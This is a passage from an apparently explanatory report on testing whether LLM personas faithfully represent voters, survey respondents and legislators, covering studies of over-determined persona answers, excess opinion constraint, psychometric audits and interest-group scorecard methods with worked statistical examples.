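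This shows that the models learned more than party labels, but not that they learned much about individuals. A model trained on half the participants can learn which proposals nearly everyone likes. Always choosing the more popular proposal might do just as well, and Gudiño-Rosero doesn't report that baseline. The agents had no past choices from the people they represented, so two participants with the same demographic details would get the same agent. Every model was more accurate for liberals than for conservatives or centrists, and for graduates than for people without a degree.

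### Why a good correlation proves little

Chumacero (2026), in *Building an Archetype*, had models vote as ideological types rather than as real people. The study used the 4,609 recorded votes of Chile's Constitutional Convention of 2021–22. Five chatbots read the description of each proposal and decided how a communist, a socialist, a social democrat, a liberal, a conservative, a libertarian, a generic left-winger and a generic right-winger should vote. They could give no answer if the description was too vague. Chumacero then calculated each of the 154 members' affinity with each archetype, which is the share of votes on which the two agreed.

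He checked these affinities against a left-right scale estimated from the members' votes, on which higher values are further right. Affinity with the left-wing archetypes followed the scale closely for every chatbot, with rank correlations of about −0.9. For the generic right-winger, the correlation was 0.82 with ChatGPT, but only 0.51 with Claude and −0.59 with Grok. Grok's right-winger therefore agreed more with the left of the Convention than with the right.

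Chumacero fixed this with a filter that keeps only the votes on which at least two archetypes take each side. The filter left between 1,195 and 2,103 votes, depending on the chatbot, and all the right-wing correlations rose to between 0.82 and 0.88. He suggests that the chatbots' ideological leanings may explain the earlier failures, but yes-bias is another possible explanation. If every archetype approves a proposal, agreement with any of them measures only how often a member votes yes, and the Convention's left-wing majority probably voted yes more often than its right-wing minority. Grok and Claude, which had the worst results before filtering, also lost the largest share of their votes to the filter.

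Chumacero also ran a check that other persona studies should copy. He calculated how often each member's votes matched the actual voting record of the most left-wing member, ignoring what the votes were about. The rank correlation between these agreement rates and the left-right scale was −0.968. Using the most right-wing member's record instead gave 0.962. These "content-blind" profiles recovered the order of the members better than any archetype, even though computing them requires no understanding of ideology.

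A little algebra shows why the test is so easy to pass. Suppose a member takes the left-wing side on a share L of the votes, and a profile takes it on a share q, chosen at random. Their expected agreement is

qL + (1 − q)(1 − L) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)L

This is a straight line in L, and it rises whenever q is above one half. Here is what it gives for three members.

| Member's left-wing votes | Agreement with a profile that is always left-wing | Agreement with a profile that is left-wing 60% of the time |
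|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 42% |

Both profiles put the members in the same order. With 2,000 votes, chance would rarely change that order, even though the second profile takes the right-wing side on four votes in ten. A high correlation therefore shows which end of the scale a profile is nearer to, but little about whether its votes are correct.

Correlating personas' positions with their targets' has a similar weakness. If three targets stand at −1, 0 and 1 and their personas at −1.5, −1 and −0.5, the correlation is perfect, yet every persona is too far left and the most conservative is off by 1.5. In a polarised legislature, placing each persona in the right party is enough to produce a high correlation. Correlations within each party and the distance between each persona and its target would be more informative.

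For Claude, Gemini and Grok, the communist, socialist and social democrat archetypes have identical correlations to three decimal places, and so do the conservative and libertarian archetypes. These models probably gave almost the same votes to every archetype on each side. The libertarian's correlation is excellent, but a persona that votes like a conservative on every question isn't a faithful libertarian.

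Chumacero considers party membership a better test because neither the scale nor the archetypes depend on it. A randomly chosen member of the right-wing UDI had a higher affinity with the conservative archetype than a randomly chosen outsider at least 99% of the time, but a generic right-wing profile coded by human experts did equally well. For Chile Digno, a mainly Communist coalition, members had a higher affinity with the communist archetype than outsiders in 76% to 80% of such comparisons, compared with 71% for the experts' generic profile. The coalition had only eleven members, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

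### Which data could support an ideal point comparison

The US House offers the best data. Members have long records, which suits a fixed-item design. Control of the House also changed in January 2023, so a test with votes from both Congresses could separate position from yes-bias. Li and colleagues tested their system on the latest votes in their data, so those votes may not be balanced.

An agreement rate of 92% does not show what the missed votes have in common. Estimating the personas' positions would show whether they are too moderate or too close to their party's average, and whether the Republican personas' errors differ from the Democratic ones'.

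An analyst could use the European Parliament data to answer similar questions about groups, but 47 mostly lopsided votes would leave wide intervals for individual members. The analyst would also need an unfolding model, since both ends of the political spectrum often vote against the middle. For instance, majorities of the far left, the Greens, ECR and ID opposed the European digital identity law, while the three centrist groups supported it. More votes in which yes is the right-wing position, such as those on conservative amendments, would help show whether ECR personas are too left-wing or just too inclined to vote yes.

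The Brazilian choices are well suited to scaling, although each is between two proposals. If people prefer proposals close to their own position and some proposals have broad appeal, the probability of choosing proposal j over proposal k is

P(j over k) = logistic(θ(aⱼ − aₖ) + qⱼ − qₖ)

Here a describes how a proposal's appeal changes along the scale, and q is its general popularity. Because each proposal appears in many pairs, the analyst needs only two values for each of the 67 proposals, rather than for each of the 2,211 possible pairs. With about 33 choices per participant, individual positions would be rough but usable. An agent that had learned only which proposals are popular could still have a fairly high agreement rate, but its θ wouldn't vary with the person it was meant to represent.

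The Chilean votes could place the archetypes precisely and show whether the communist stands to the left of the social democrat. They can't measure fidelity, because an archetype has no real person as its target. The Stanford class has real targets, but only thirty people and ten proposals, which are too few to estimate the cutpoints well. A future class could ask each student about fifty or more proposals and ask several hundred other people about the same ones to set the scale.

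## Simulated populations compared with survey respondents

Pollsters want a simulated public whose combined answers resemble real survey results, and a correct average doesn't guarantee that resemblance. In this example, four people each take a liberal (L) or conservative (C) position on taxes and then on abortion. Each persona represents the person in its row.

| | People | Persona set 1 | Persona set 2 |
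|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L, L | L, L | C, C |
| 2 | L, C | L, L | C, L |
| 3 | C, L | C, C | L, C |
| 4 | C, C | C, C | L, L |

Score L as −1 and C as 1, and let θ be the average of a respondent's two answers.

| Measure | People | Persona set 1 | Persona set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean θ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of θ | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Correlation between the issues | 0 | 1 | 0 |
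| Effective number of dimensions | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Agreement with the targets | – | 75% | 0% |

All three groups split evenly on both issues, but set 1 consists of two opposed camps, while half of the real people hold mixed views. Set 2 matches the real population's distribution of views exactly, but all of its individual answers are wrong.

The effective number of dimensions here is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the eigenvalues of the item correlation matrix. For N items it equals N/(1 + (N − 1)r²), where r² is the average squared correlation between different items. It ranges from 1 when all the items are perfectly correlated to N when they are uncorrelated. Most simulated populations err in the direction of set 1.

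### Over-determined answers

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic Europeans, each based on a respondent in the European Social Survey, with 500 from each of 28 countries. The prompt gave the respondent's country, nine facts about their life (such as age, education and health), and their answers to 21 questions about personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, religion and climate change. The researchers sent each question in a separate call, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

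The researchers used the same regression to predict people's and personas' answers from those 31 attributes. In the first three rows of the table, a value of 1 equals the variance of real people's answers to the same question.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Explained by the persona's attributes | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
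| Unexplained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Effective dimensions (out of 15) | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |
| Correlation with the matched person | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |

A persona's attributes determine its answers far more tightly than they determine the answers of the people it describes, which Suchecki and Florès call over-determination. When asked whether children should above all learn obedience, GPT-5-mini relied mostly on how much the person valued following rules. The variation in its answers due to the attributes alone was 1.2 times the total variation in people's answers.

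The models tend to rely on the attribute closest in meaning to the question. For example, the value placed on equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers about reducing income differences, but only 14% of the predictable part of survey respondents' answers, for which country was more informative. If the same few values determine answers to many questions, those answers will be correlated, which would explain the missing dimensions.

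A persona built this way is more like a forecast of the typical answer than a random person who fits the profile, but it isn't a very good forecast. A regression trained on other people's answers, using the same 31 attributes, had a correlation of 0.44 with the matched people. The models also placed the average answer about half a human standard deviation from the real one. GPT-5-mini made 89% of its personas "quite interested" in politics, compared with 33% of people.

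Noise accounts for some of the unexplained variation among people, but Suchecki and Florès calculate that it would have to make up more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer to explain the gap in predictability.

The gap in dimensions is less certain, because random error weakens correlations, which raises the participation ratio. If 55% of the variation in people's answers is stable, as in Broockman's two-wave survey of policy opinions, and 82.5% of the variation in GPT-5-mini's is stable, as in repeated runs, removing the noise from both would lower the ratio to about 5.3 for people and 4.1 for the model. If people's answers were 70% stable, their ratio would be about 7.1. The personas' answers still have fewer dimensions than people's, but the gap may be much smaller than five against ten.

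Asking the personas again doesn't make up for the individual variation they lack. GPT-5-mini's variation from run to run was only 12% of the variation among people that the attributes left unexplained. Hiding the three most influential attributes for each question roughly halved the explained variation, but the model then relied more on some of the remaining attributes.

Both models are small and no longer current, and they were prompted to play "a consumer", in English, for all 28 countries. Studies with newer models find the same problem.

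### Excess constraint in American surveys

Real citizens' opinions on different issues are only loosely connected. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared personas from 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, on 52 attitude questions. The personas, built from demographic traits, showed substantially more constraint, meaning that their opinions on different issues were more closely connected. Holding those traits constant removed far more of the constraint among personas than among respondents, so the personas' opinions are connected largely because the same traits generate them. The personas also overemphasised the leading dimension of real opinion and lacked much of the structure beyond it.

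*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compares simulated personas with respondents to three American surveys. Answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among personas as among people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in personas' answers as in people's. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced model tested, was the most extreme on every measure, but it answered all the questions in one call, which may have made its answers more consistent.

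One remedy is to make the answers more random, which weakens the correlations but also makes the personas change sides more often than real people do. Over ten days, real respondents moved to the other side of an issue in 8.1% of cases. With the usual remedies, such as a higher sampling temperature or an invented life story, personas run on the open model Qwen did so in 15% to 18% of cases. A simulated panel would therefore show about twice as much opinion change as really happened.

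Bang and colleagues instead gave each persona lasting traits drawn at random: a level of interest in politics, a set of value priorities, and issue-by-issue departures from the party line, which were more common among less interested personas. A persona might, for example, be noticeably more conservative on taxes than most people who share its general politics. These departures, which were written into the prompt, are the lasting deviations ν in the model of citizens' opinions. They also raised the probability of each persona's most likely answers and adjusted the totals to match published results for each party.

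With Qwen, on the survey used to develop the method, correlations across issues fell to 1.1 times the human level, and personas changed sides in 7.4% of cases. The full pattern of correlations still differed from the human pattern by about 50% more than two samples of real people differ from each other. With GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the simpler methods did better than this one when both had the party totals. Because the quirks are random, they can make a simulated public more realistic but can't help a persona match a particular person.

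### What richer information repairs

Real information about individuals should help with both problems. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, then completed surveys and experiments. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 plays each person. The researchers hid the answers it had to predict and removed questions that closely overlapped with the prompt.

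| Source of the prediction | Accuracy on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row shows test-retest agreement, a benchmark that a perfect forecast could exceed. The combined personas reach 92% of this benchmark, but always giving the most common answer reaches 75%. The combined personas close about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and the benchmark, and the demographic personas close about a twentieth.

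Park and colleagues also tracked how far each method distorted the sample as a whole.

| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the mean answer, in human standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Standard deviation of answers, relative to people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Average correlation between items | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
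| Share of variation on the first component | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |

The richer prompts therefore reduced the collapse onto one dimension by 64%, but the first component still accounted for 1.7 times as much variation among the personas as among people. Park and colleagues also trained an open model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers. It did better, reaching 75.2% accuracy and closing between 62% and 77% of each gap on the measures of answers and their structure. Training the same model on demographics alone raised its accuracy only to 62.2%.

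The improvement came from information about the individual. Demographic personas agreed more often with a generic persona, which was given no information (75%), than with their own targets (61%). Combined personas agreed more often with their targets (73%) than with the generic persona (64%). A much shorter interview might work nearly as well, since randomly discarding 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

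Results on new kinds of question are less encouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, ran 19 preregistered studies with members of the Twin-2K-500 panel and digital twins built from each member's 500 earlier answers. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins' answers and those of their human counterparts was only 0.2. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the outcomes, and the twins did worse on political subjects than on social ones or personality.

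The twins' accuracy was 75%, but that figure measures closeness on the answer scale, and random answers scored 63%. Twins built from demographics alone were about as accurate as those built from full profiles. Accuracy and correlation can diverge sharply. On a question about feeling a lack of control, the full profile raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but the accuracy only from 89% to 91%.

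Park and colleagues had an easier task in one respect, because their personas predicted some General Social Survey answers from other answers to the same survey. Peng and colleagues included studies that nobody had run before, and they used an older model, GPT-4.1. An agent meant to vote on unfamiliar proposals faces a task closer to Peng and colleagues'.

### Audits with questionnaires built for people

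Psychometric audits test whether synthetic answers behave like measurements of a real trait. In *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) used a fixed-item design to place 1,300 demographically matched personas on a scale estimated from 6,245 Korean adults' answers to 14 questions about digital skills. Their Rasch model gives every item the same discrimination.

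They checked each item's infit, which compares the actual squared errors with the errors the model expects. For yes-or-no answers it is

infit = Σ(y − p)² / Σp(1 − p)

where y is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. It should be close to 1. On 12 of the 14 items the personas scored between 0.45 and 0.68, which means that their answers were much too predictable. A tester could run the same check on personas and political items.

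Personas almost never chose the lowest answer, "not at all". Among personas whose profiles listed no internet use in the past month, 17% of answers about computer skills were "not at all", compared with 78% among people who reported the same. The equivalent error in politics would be a persona that never takes the most extreme position its target holds. Cronbach's α, a standard measure of internal consistency, didn't reveal this problem, since it was about 0.94 for the personas and between 0.94 and 0.97 for people.

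Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models on a workplace survey of 263 Lithuanian employees and compared them with a Gaussian copula, a statistical program that copies the distribution of each answer and the correlations between answers without processing language. On a combined score of similarity to the human data, the copula reached 0.82 using only other respondents' answers, and the best language model reached 0.81. The synthetic data also produced statistically significant indirect effects on four of seven causal paths where the human data had none, and a researcher could easily mistake these effects for discoveries.

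Newer models don't seem to fix this problem. The follow-up in *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) covers 47 models with a corrected scoring method. In five of ten product lines, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and it did not score higher by that much in any of the ten.

### What excess constraint does to ideal points

A set of answers that fits one dimension too well makes the items look too informative. Suppose positions have a standard deviation of 1 and every item has the same β. Each person's underlying support for a proposal is βθ plus logistic noise, which has a variance of about 3.3. Support for two different proposals then has a correlation of

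r = β² / (β² + 3.3)

so β = √(3.3r/(1 − r)). The table applies this to the average correlations in the data from Park and colleagues. Those are correlations between recorded answers on mixed subjects, so the values of β are only illustrative. The standard errors are for a person whose position is at every item's cutpoint.

| Source of the answers | Average correlation | Implied β | Standard error from 20 items | Items needed for a standard error of 0.33 |
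|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.67 | About 80 |
| Interview and survey personas | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.48 | About 40 |
| Demographic personas | 0.36 | 1.36 | 0.33 | 20 |

A team that piloted its test on demographic personas would think 20 questions were enough when it needed about 80. Scoring real people with the inflated β would also misplace them. If every cutpoint is 0, doubling β halves each person's estimated distance from 0. A person at 1 would be estimated near 0.5, with a standard error half as large as it should be, so the real public would look more moderate and more precisely measured than it is.

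The reverse happens when an analyst scores personas with item parameters estimated from people's answers. A persona at 1 on its own scale moves to about 2, because under those parameters only an extreme position can explain such consistent answers.

Direct evidence of inflated discriminations comes from outside politics. Song and Hong describe an earlier test with a questionnaire on social and emotional skills, in which simulated answers gave new items discriminations far above the human values. Their own Rasch model fixes β, so when they estimated the items from synthetic answers alone, the extra consistency spread the item difficulties apart instead. The hardest item's distance from the average was three to four times the full range of difficulties estimated from human answers.

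The distortion doesn't always go in that direction. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) points out that when simulated test-takers are too alike, the estimated difficulties can bunch together and become unreliable, especially for easy questions that nearly all of them answer correctly. Lopsided votes in a legislature cause the same problem. Personas can be both too alike on each question and too consistent across questions, so a fixed multiplier is not a sound way to correct synthetic item values.

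These two errors can also hide each other. Add up 20 answers from each respondent, all scored so that higher means more conservative. If each answer has variance v and the average correlation is r, the variance of the total is

20v(1 + 19r)

For people, with v = 1 and r = 0.12, the variance of total scores is 65.6. For the demographic personas of Park and colleagues, the standard deviation on each question is 0.70 of the human level, so v is 0.49. With r = 0.36, the variance of their total scores is 76.8, and the standard deviation is only 8% larger than people's. An analyst who checked only the spread of total scores would see almost nothing wrong, even though each answer varies far too little and the correlations between answers are three times as strong as people's.

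The errors are easier to see within parties. Suppose Democrats average −0.5 and Republicans 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1 in each party, so that 31% of Democrats are to the right of 0. On one survey, personas run on the open model Gemma widened the gap between the parties' answers by a factor of 1.76 and reduced the spread within each party to 0.56 of the human level. If the positions changed by the same factors, only 6% of Democrats would be to the right of 0. An analyst using such personas to estimate how many Democrats a conservative proposal might win over would badly underestimate the number.

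Such a simulated population can still look convincing because left and right appear where readers expect them. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) distinguishes this recognizable political structure from fidelity to the population. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends treating a structure cleaner than the human one as a failure. This is sensible advice for ideal point methods, where researchers usually take a better fit as a good sign.

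### Tests for a population of personas

People and personas should answer the same items, and the items should first pass the checks for differential functioning. The analyst can then compare the two groups on five properties.

| Property | What to compare | What can make a bad population pass |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average answer to each item, then mean θ | Errors in opposite directions on different items |
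| Spread | The standard deviation of each item and of θ, overall and within parties | Low variation on each item combined with excess correlation |
| Item correlations | Both their average strength and their pattern | Random answers |
| Dimensions | The first component's share, the participation ratio, and predictions of held-out answers | Random answers |
| Match to individuals | Agreement on each item, and the correlation across people | Giving everyone the popular answer |

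A simulated population can't be assumed to match even the mean of survey responses. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a survey of 996 Americans in which simulating each person from demographics tripled the error in the distribution of answers, compared with asking the model for the overall distribution. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, found that persona prompts gave no clear overall gain on American data from the World Values Survey and made the results worse in many cases.

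Persona details can be especially harmful when a model invents them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, started with census profiles and let models write progressively more of each persona. As the models wrote more, the simulated electorate moved steadily to the left, until in one run every American state voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election. The interviews that helped in Park and colleagues' study were also long, but real people had supplied the details.

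Random answers appear twice in the table because noise weakens correlations and adds apparent dimensions. In Park and colleagues' study, personas based on a short self-written paragraph had the weakest item correlations and collapsed least onto one dimension of any simulation, yet they predicted individuals worst. The analyst should therefore ask each persona the same questions twice, ideally reworded the second time, and compare its consistency with human test-retest figures before interpreting the correlations between items. If personas are much less stable than people, comparing their structure with that of human responses means little.

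The standard for the first four tests should be the difference between two random halves of the human sample. Results for each property should be reported separately. In the follow-up audit by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, a second sample of 100 real people got a lower combined score than the best models, so at that sample size the score couldn't rank models against real respondents. The score's correlation component also compared only the pattern of correlations, so doubling every correlation would not have lowered it.

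The fairest baseline for predicting individuals' answers is a regression that uses the same profiles and learns from other people's answers. The follow-up audit included 14 decision models, a new type that returns a probability for every possible answer. All 14 predicted individuals' answers less well than the frequencies of other respondents' answers did, mainly because their average predictions were off. But the regression beat those frequencies by only 1%, so the profiles contained very little information about how individuals would answer. A developer whose personas fail this test should run such a regression before looking for a better model.

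## Interest-group scorecards and the votes they choose

Interest groups that rate members of Congress choose which votes to count, whereas tests of personas usually take their questions from a survey or a parliament's agenda. Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal group, picks about twenty votes a year, declares which side was right on each, and reports how often each member took that side. This is much like grading answers against a rubric, and political scientists have spent decades working out how the choice of votes affects the scores.

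### How a score is made

ADA and a conservative rival, Americans for Constitutional Action, did most to popularise the percentage score, according to Charnock (2018), in *More Than a Score*. Earlier scorecards were detailed tables of votes. The new ones gave a single number:

score = 100 × right votes / scored votes

Groups differ in how they treat missed votes. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, divides the number of votes a member cast in line with its position by the number of votes the member cast. A group can instead count every absence as a vote against its position. A member who votes with the group on 15 of 20 votes and misses the other five scores 100 under the first rule and 75 under the second.

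Every vote has the same weight, so a subject counts for more when a scorecard includes several votes on it. The National Education Association (NEA), a teachers' union, used 22 votes in its House ratings for 2013–14. *Pick Your Poison* (Kisaalita, 2020) counts nine on the budget and only about half with any direct link to education policy. Three of the 22 were on charter schools, so that subject accounted for 14% of a member's score.

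Scorecards are also meant to change votes. The NEA's *Scored Votes* (2026) explains that the union notifies members of Congress in writing when a vote will or may count toward their scores. A member's score may therefore partly reflect a wish to score well.

### How closely scores follow ideal points

*The R2 = .93* (Brunell, Koetzle and colleagues 1999) reports that ADA's scores and those of the American Conservative Union (ACU) correlated at −0.93 in the Senate and −0.92 in the House between 1971 and 1996. The two groups mostly used different votes. In 1995, they had one Senate vote and four House votes in common. Both sets of scores evidently reflected the main left-right division.

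Party alone can produce correlations nearly this high. If the party averages are four within-party standard deviations apart, a score that gives every Democrat 0 and every Republican 100 correlates at 0.89 with members' true positions.

How closely a scorecard matches ideal points depends on whether the researcher uses the group's percentages or only the votes it chose. Sarah Anderson found in 2012 that the NEA's percentages correlated with NOMINATE positions at between the mid-0.70s and the low 0.80s. Kisaalita fitted an IRT model to the votes the NEA chose between 2007 and 2014, and the resulting positions correlated at 0.95 or 0.96 with those from the full record. The two analyses don't cover the same data, but the difference suggests that turning votes into percentages can lose a good deal of information.

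Shaffer (1989) tested whether the votes ADA chooses form a reliable and valid measure of liberalism. A score is reliable if other votes of the same kind would give much the same result, and valid if it actually measures liberalism. In *The Stability of Congressional Roll-Call Indexes*, Herrera, Epperlein and Smith (1995) examined ADA's ratings alongside three similar indexes. They confirmed earlier findings that the indexes were highly reliable and valid, and found that they were also very stable over time.

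High reliability is weaker evidence than it sounds. For N votes with an average correlation of r, Cronbach's α is

α = Nr / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Twenty votes with an average correlation of 0.5 give 0.95. Twenty votes that split the chamber identically give 1, although they contain no more information than one vote.

A score also needs a margin of error. *National Journal* named John Kerry the most liberal senator of 2003 based on 62 votes chosen by its staff, but he had missed 60% of them. In *"The Most Liberal Senator"?*, Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004) estimated a 0.30 probability that Kerry was the most liberal and could not rule out that he was only the twentieth.

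### Artificial extremism

In *Artificial Extremism in Interest Group Ratings* (1992), Snyder argued that scorecards make legislators look more extreme than they are, because groups prefer close votes to lopsided ones. A close vote usually has its cutpoint near the middle of the chamber, so it separates left from right but not moderate conservatives from extreme ones.

A simple example from Voteview's *Geometry of Perfect One Dimensional Voting* illustrates this. It has six legislators and a cutpoint between each pair of neighbours. Suppose the legislators are evenly spaced and always vote for the nearer outcome. The table gives the percentage of conservative votes each would cast if the five cutpoints were spread out (at −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8) and if they were all close to 0.

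| Position | Cutpoints spread out | Cutpoints close to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.6 | 20 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 40 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 100 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 |

The legislators are the same in both columns, but in the second they appear as two unanimous camps. When legislators vote without error, each one's score is the share of cutpoints to their left. The distribution of scores therefore depends as much on where the cutpoints of the group's chosen votes fall as on where the legislators stand.

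Random error reduces the effect but does not remove it. With β = 2, a moderate at 0.5 has an expected score of 60 when the five cutpoints are at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and 73 when all five are at 0. Moving the cutpoints to 0 also widens the gap between this moderate and one at −0.5 from 20 points to 46, and narrows the gap between members at 1 and 2 from about 18 points to 10.

An ideal point model can partly undo this because it also estimates the cutpoints. If every cutpoint is at 0, a long-run score S corresponds to a position of ln(S/(100 − S))/β, which recovers the position 0.5 from a score of 73. But on a scorecard of twenty such votes, a member at 2 has about a 70% chance of scoring 100, in which case the votes set no upper limit on the member's position. *Cutpoint-Adjusted Interest Group Ratings* (Herron 2000) corrects the percentages themselves, which brought them closer to legislators'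 true preferences in simulations.

The ACU's 2017 ratings appear to fit Snyder's argument closely. Among Senate Democrats, Joe Manchin had the highest score, 8, and Heidi Heitkamp and Joe Donnelly scored 0. The lowest Republican score was Susan Collins's 48, and no senator fell between Manchin and Collins. NOMINATE also places Manchin and Collins next to each other, but only 0.053 apart on a scale from −1 to 1, while Manchin is 0.707 from the most liberal Democrat. It ranks Heitkamp and Donnelly as the next most conservative Democrats after Manchin.

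Kisaalita shows how the choice of votes contributed. Four Senate votes led to Neil Gorsuch's confirmation to the Supreme Court that April, and the three Democrats sided with nearly all the Republicans on three of them. The ACU scored only the other one, a change to the Senate's rules that passed on a straight party-line vote.

Environmental scores can be just as polarised. *League of Conservation Voters Releases National Environmental Scorecard for Maine's Delegation* (Maine Conservation Voters, 2025) lists Collins at 0% for 2024 and Maine's other senator, Angus King, at 100%. Cama (2026) reports in *Greens look to midterms with congressional scorecard* that 118 Democrats tied at 100% in the League's scorecard for 2025.

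Kisaalita also tested Snyder's claim on House votes from 1980 to 2017 and found evidence against it. For each year, she built a comparison set of up to twenty votes with evenly spaced cutpoints, choosing the most discriminating vote available in each interval. The average distance between the parties was 2.07 with her votes and 1.83 with either the ADA's or the ACU's.

This doesn't settle the matter, because Snyder's argument is about percentages but she compared ideal points, which are less prone to the distortion he described. Her comparison set may also have exaggerated the distance between the parties, because in a polarised House the most discriminating votes are often those that divide the parties most cleanly.

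### Friends and opponents

A group may care more about differences among its allies than among its opponents. Suppose a conservative group rates the same six legislators on five votes with cutpoints at 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8. From left to right, the legislators score 0, 0, 0, 20, 60 and 100. The three on the left get identical scores, and the moderate conservative at 0.2 is only 20 points above them.

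Brunell and colleagues found this pattern in the ADA's scores for the House. Republicans bunched near the bottom, with a standard deviation of 18.7, while Democrats spread across nearly the whole scale, with a standard deviation of 28.1. The ACU's scores are weaker evidence for it. Many Democrats scored between 0 and 10, but their standard deviation was 24.2, larger than the Republicans' 21.8.

The extremes of the two scales don't match well either. Of 1,031 House scores of 0 from the ACU, only 18.5% belonged to members who scored 100 from ADA that year. Absences could explain part of this, because if a missed vote counts as wrong, it lowers an ally's score but can't lower an opponent's score of 0.

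Brunell and colleagues tried to correct for errors in one scorecard by using an opposed one. In a regression of party loyalty on ideology, they used the ACU's scores to correct the ADA's, and the estimated effect of ideology rose by nearly 11%. *Interest Group Ratings and Regression Inconsistency* (Herron 2001) showed that this correction fails because the two groups' errors are correlated. For example, if both groups choose votes that split the chamber down the middle, both scorecards make a moderate Republican look too conservative.

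### Scores that shift and stretch

Groups pick new votes every year, so a member's score can change when the member hasn't. Groseclose, Levitt and Snyder (1999), in *Comparing Interest Group Scores across Time and Chambers*, treat this rather like inflation. Each year's published scores are a shifted and stretched version of a common scale:

published score = a + b × adjusted score

We can estimate a and b from members who serve in both years. Suppose two members whose views haven't changed score 20 and 60 in the first year, then 45 and 65 in the second. The gap between them has shrunk from 40 points to 20, so b is 0.5, and a is 45 − 0.5 × 20 = 35. A newcomer who scores 55 in the second year would have scored (55 − 35)/0.5 = 40 in the first. Without the adjustment, the newcomer would look 15 points more liberal on ADA's first-year scale than they are.

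When many members return, the estimate can still be sound even if some of them change their views, but a shared move to the left could still be mistaken for a change in the votes chosen. Anderson and Habel (2009), in *Revisiting Adjusted ADA Scores for the U.S. Congress, 1947–2007*, replicated the adjustment and extended it to 2007.

A straight-line conversion can't separate members with the same score. Everyone at 0 in the second year of the example moves to −70, moderates and extremists alike. Brunell and colleagues compared the parties using adjusted scores, and the Republicans were still bunched together.

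### What scorecards do well

A scorecard's publisher states openly which values count towards the score, so anyone who disagrees with the Club for Growth Foundation's *2025 Congressional Scorecard* (2026) about what helps the economy can read a score of 100 as a warning. Clinton and colleagues stress that an ideal point only ranks members relative to each other on the votes analysed, and a researcher has to decide afterwards what the scale means. An analyst can also use a scorecard to score a single persona, whereas estimating cutpoints takes answers from many people.

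A scorecard's other advantage is that it can cover a single issue. Civil liberties sometimes divide Republicans, and Montoya, of the ACLU, counts ten in Congress who voted with the organisation at least a quarter of the time in 2025. General left-right positions would be little help in identifying those ten. Anderson recommended issue scores for this reason, especially on subjects such as agriculture that divide members of the same party.

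Kisaalita found that positions based only on education votes correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with positions based on all votes, and concluded that education has no separate dimension in modern Congresses. That conclusion may be too strong, since correlations across a whole chamber mostly reflect differences between the parties.

### Choosing criteria for a persona

Suppose a persona's target is the legislator at 0.2 in the six-member example, but the persona is at 1.0. If every criterion is a position that all conservatives share, both score 100 and the persona looks perfect. If the cutpoints are spread out instead, the target scores 60 and the persona still scores 100.

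A rubric for this target therefore needs criteria that separate it from members on both its left and its right. One might be that the persona supports a small cut in income tax, which members to the target's left would oppose. Another might be that it rejects abolishing income tax, a policy that members further right would support. The rubric's author can't reliably tell from a question's wording where it will divide people, so it is safer to ask real people the questions first and see who says yes.

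Random selection is a good safeguard when the criteria come from past votes. Kisaalita drew hundreds of random samples from the modern congressional record and found that 25 votes were enough to recover positions consistent with the full record. The ADA and the ACU each pick about that many by hand, though a persona test that has to detect small gaps would need more.

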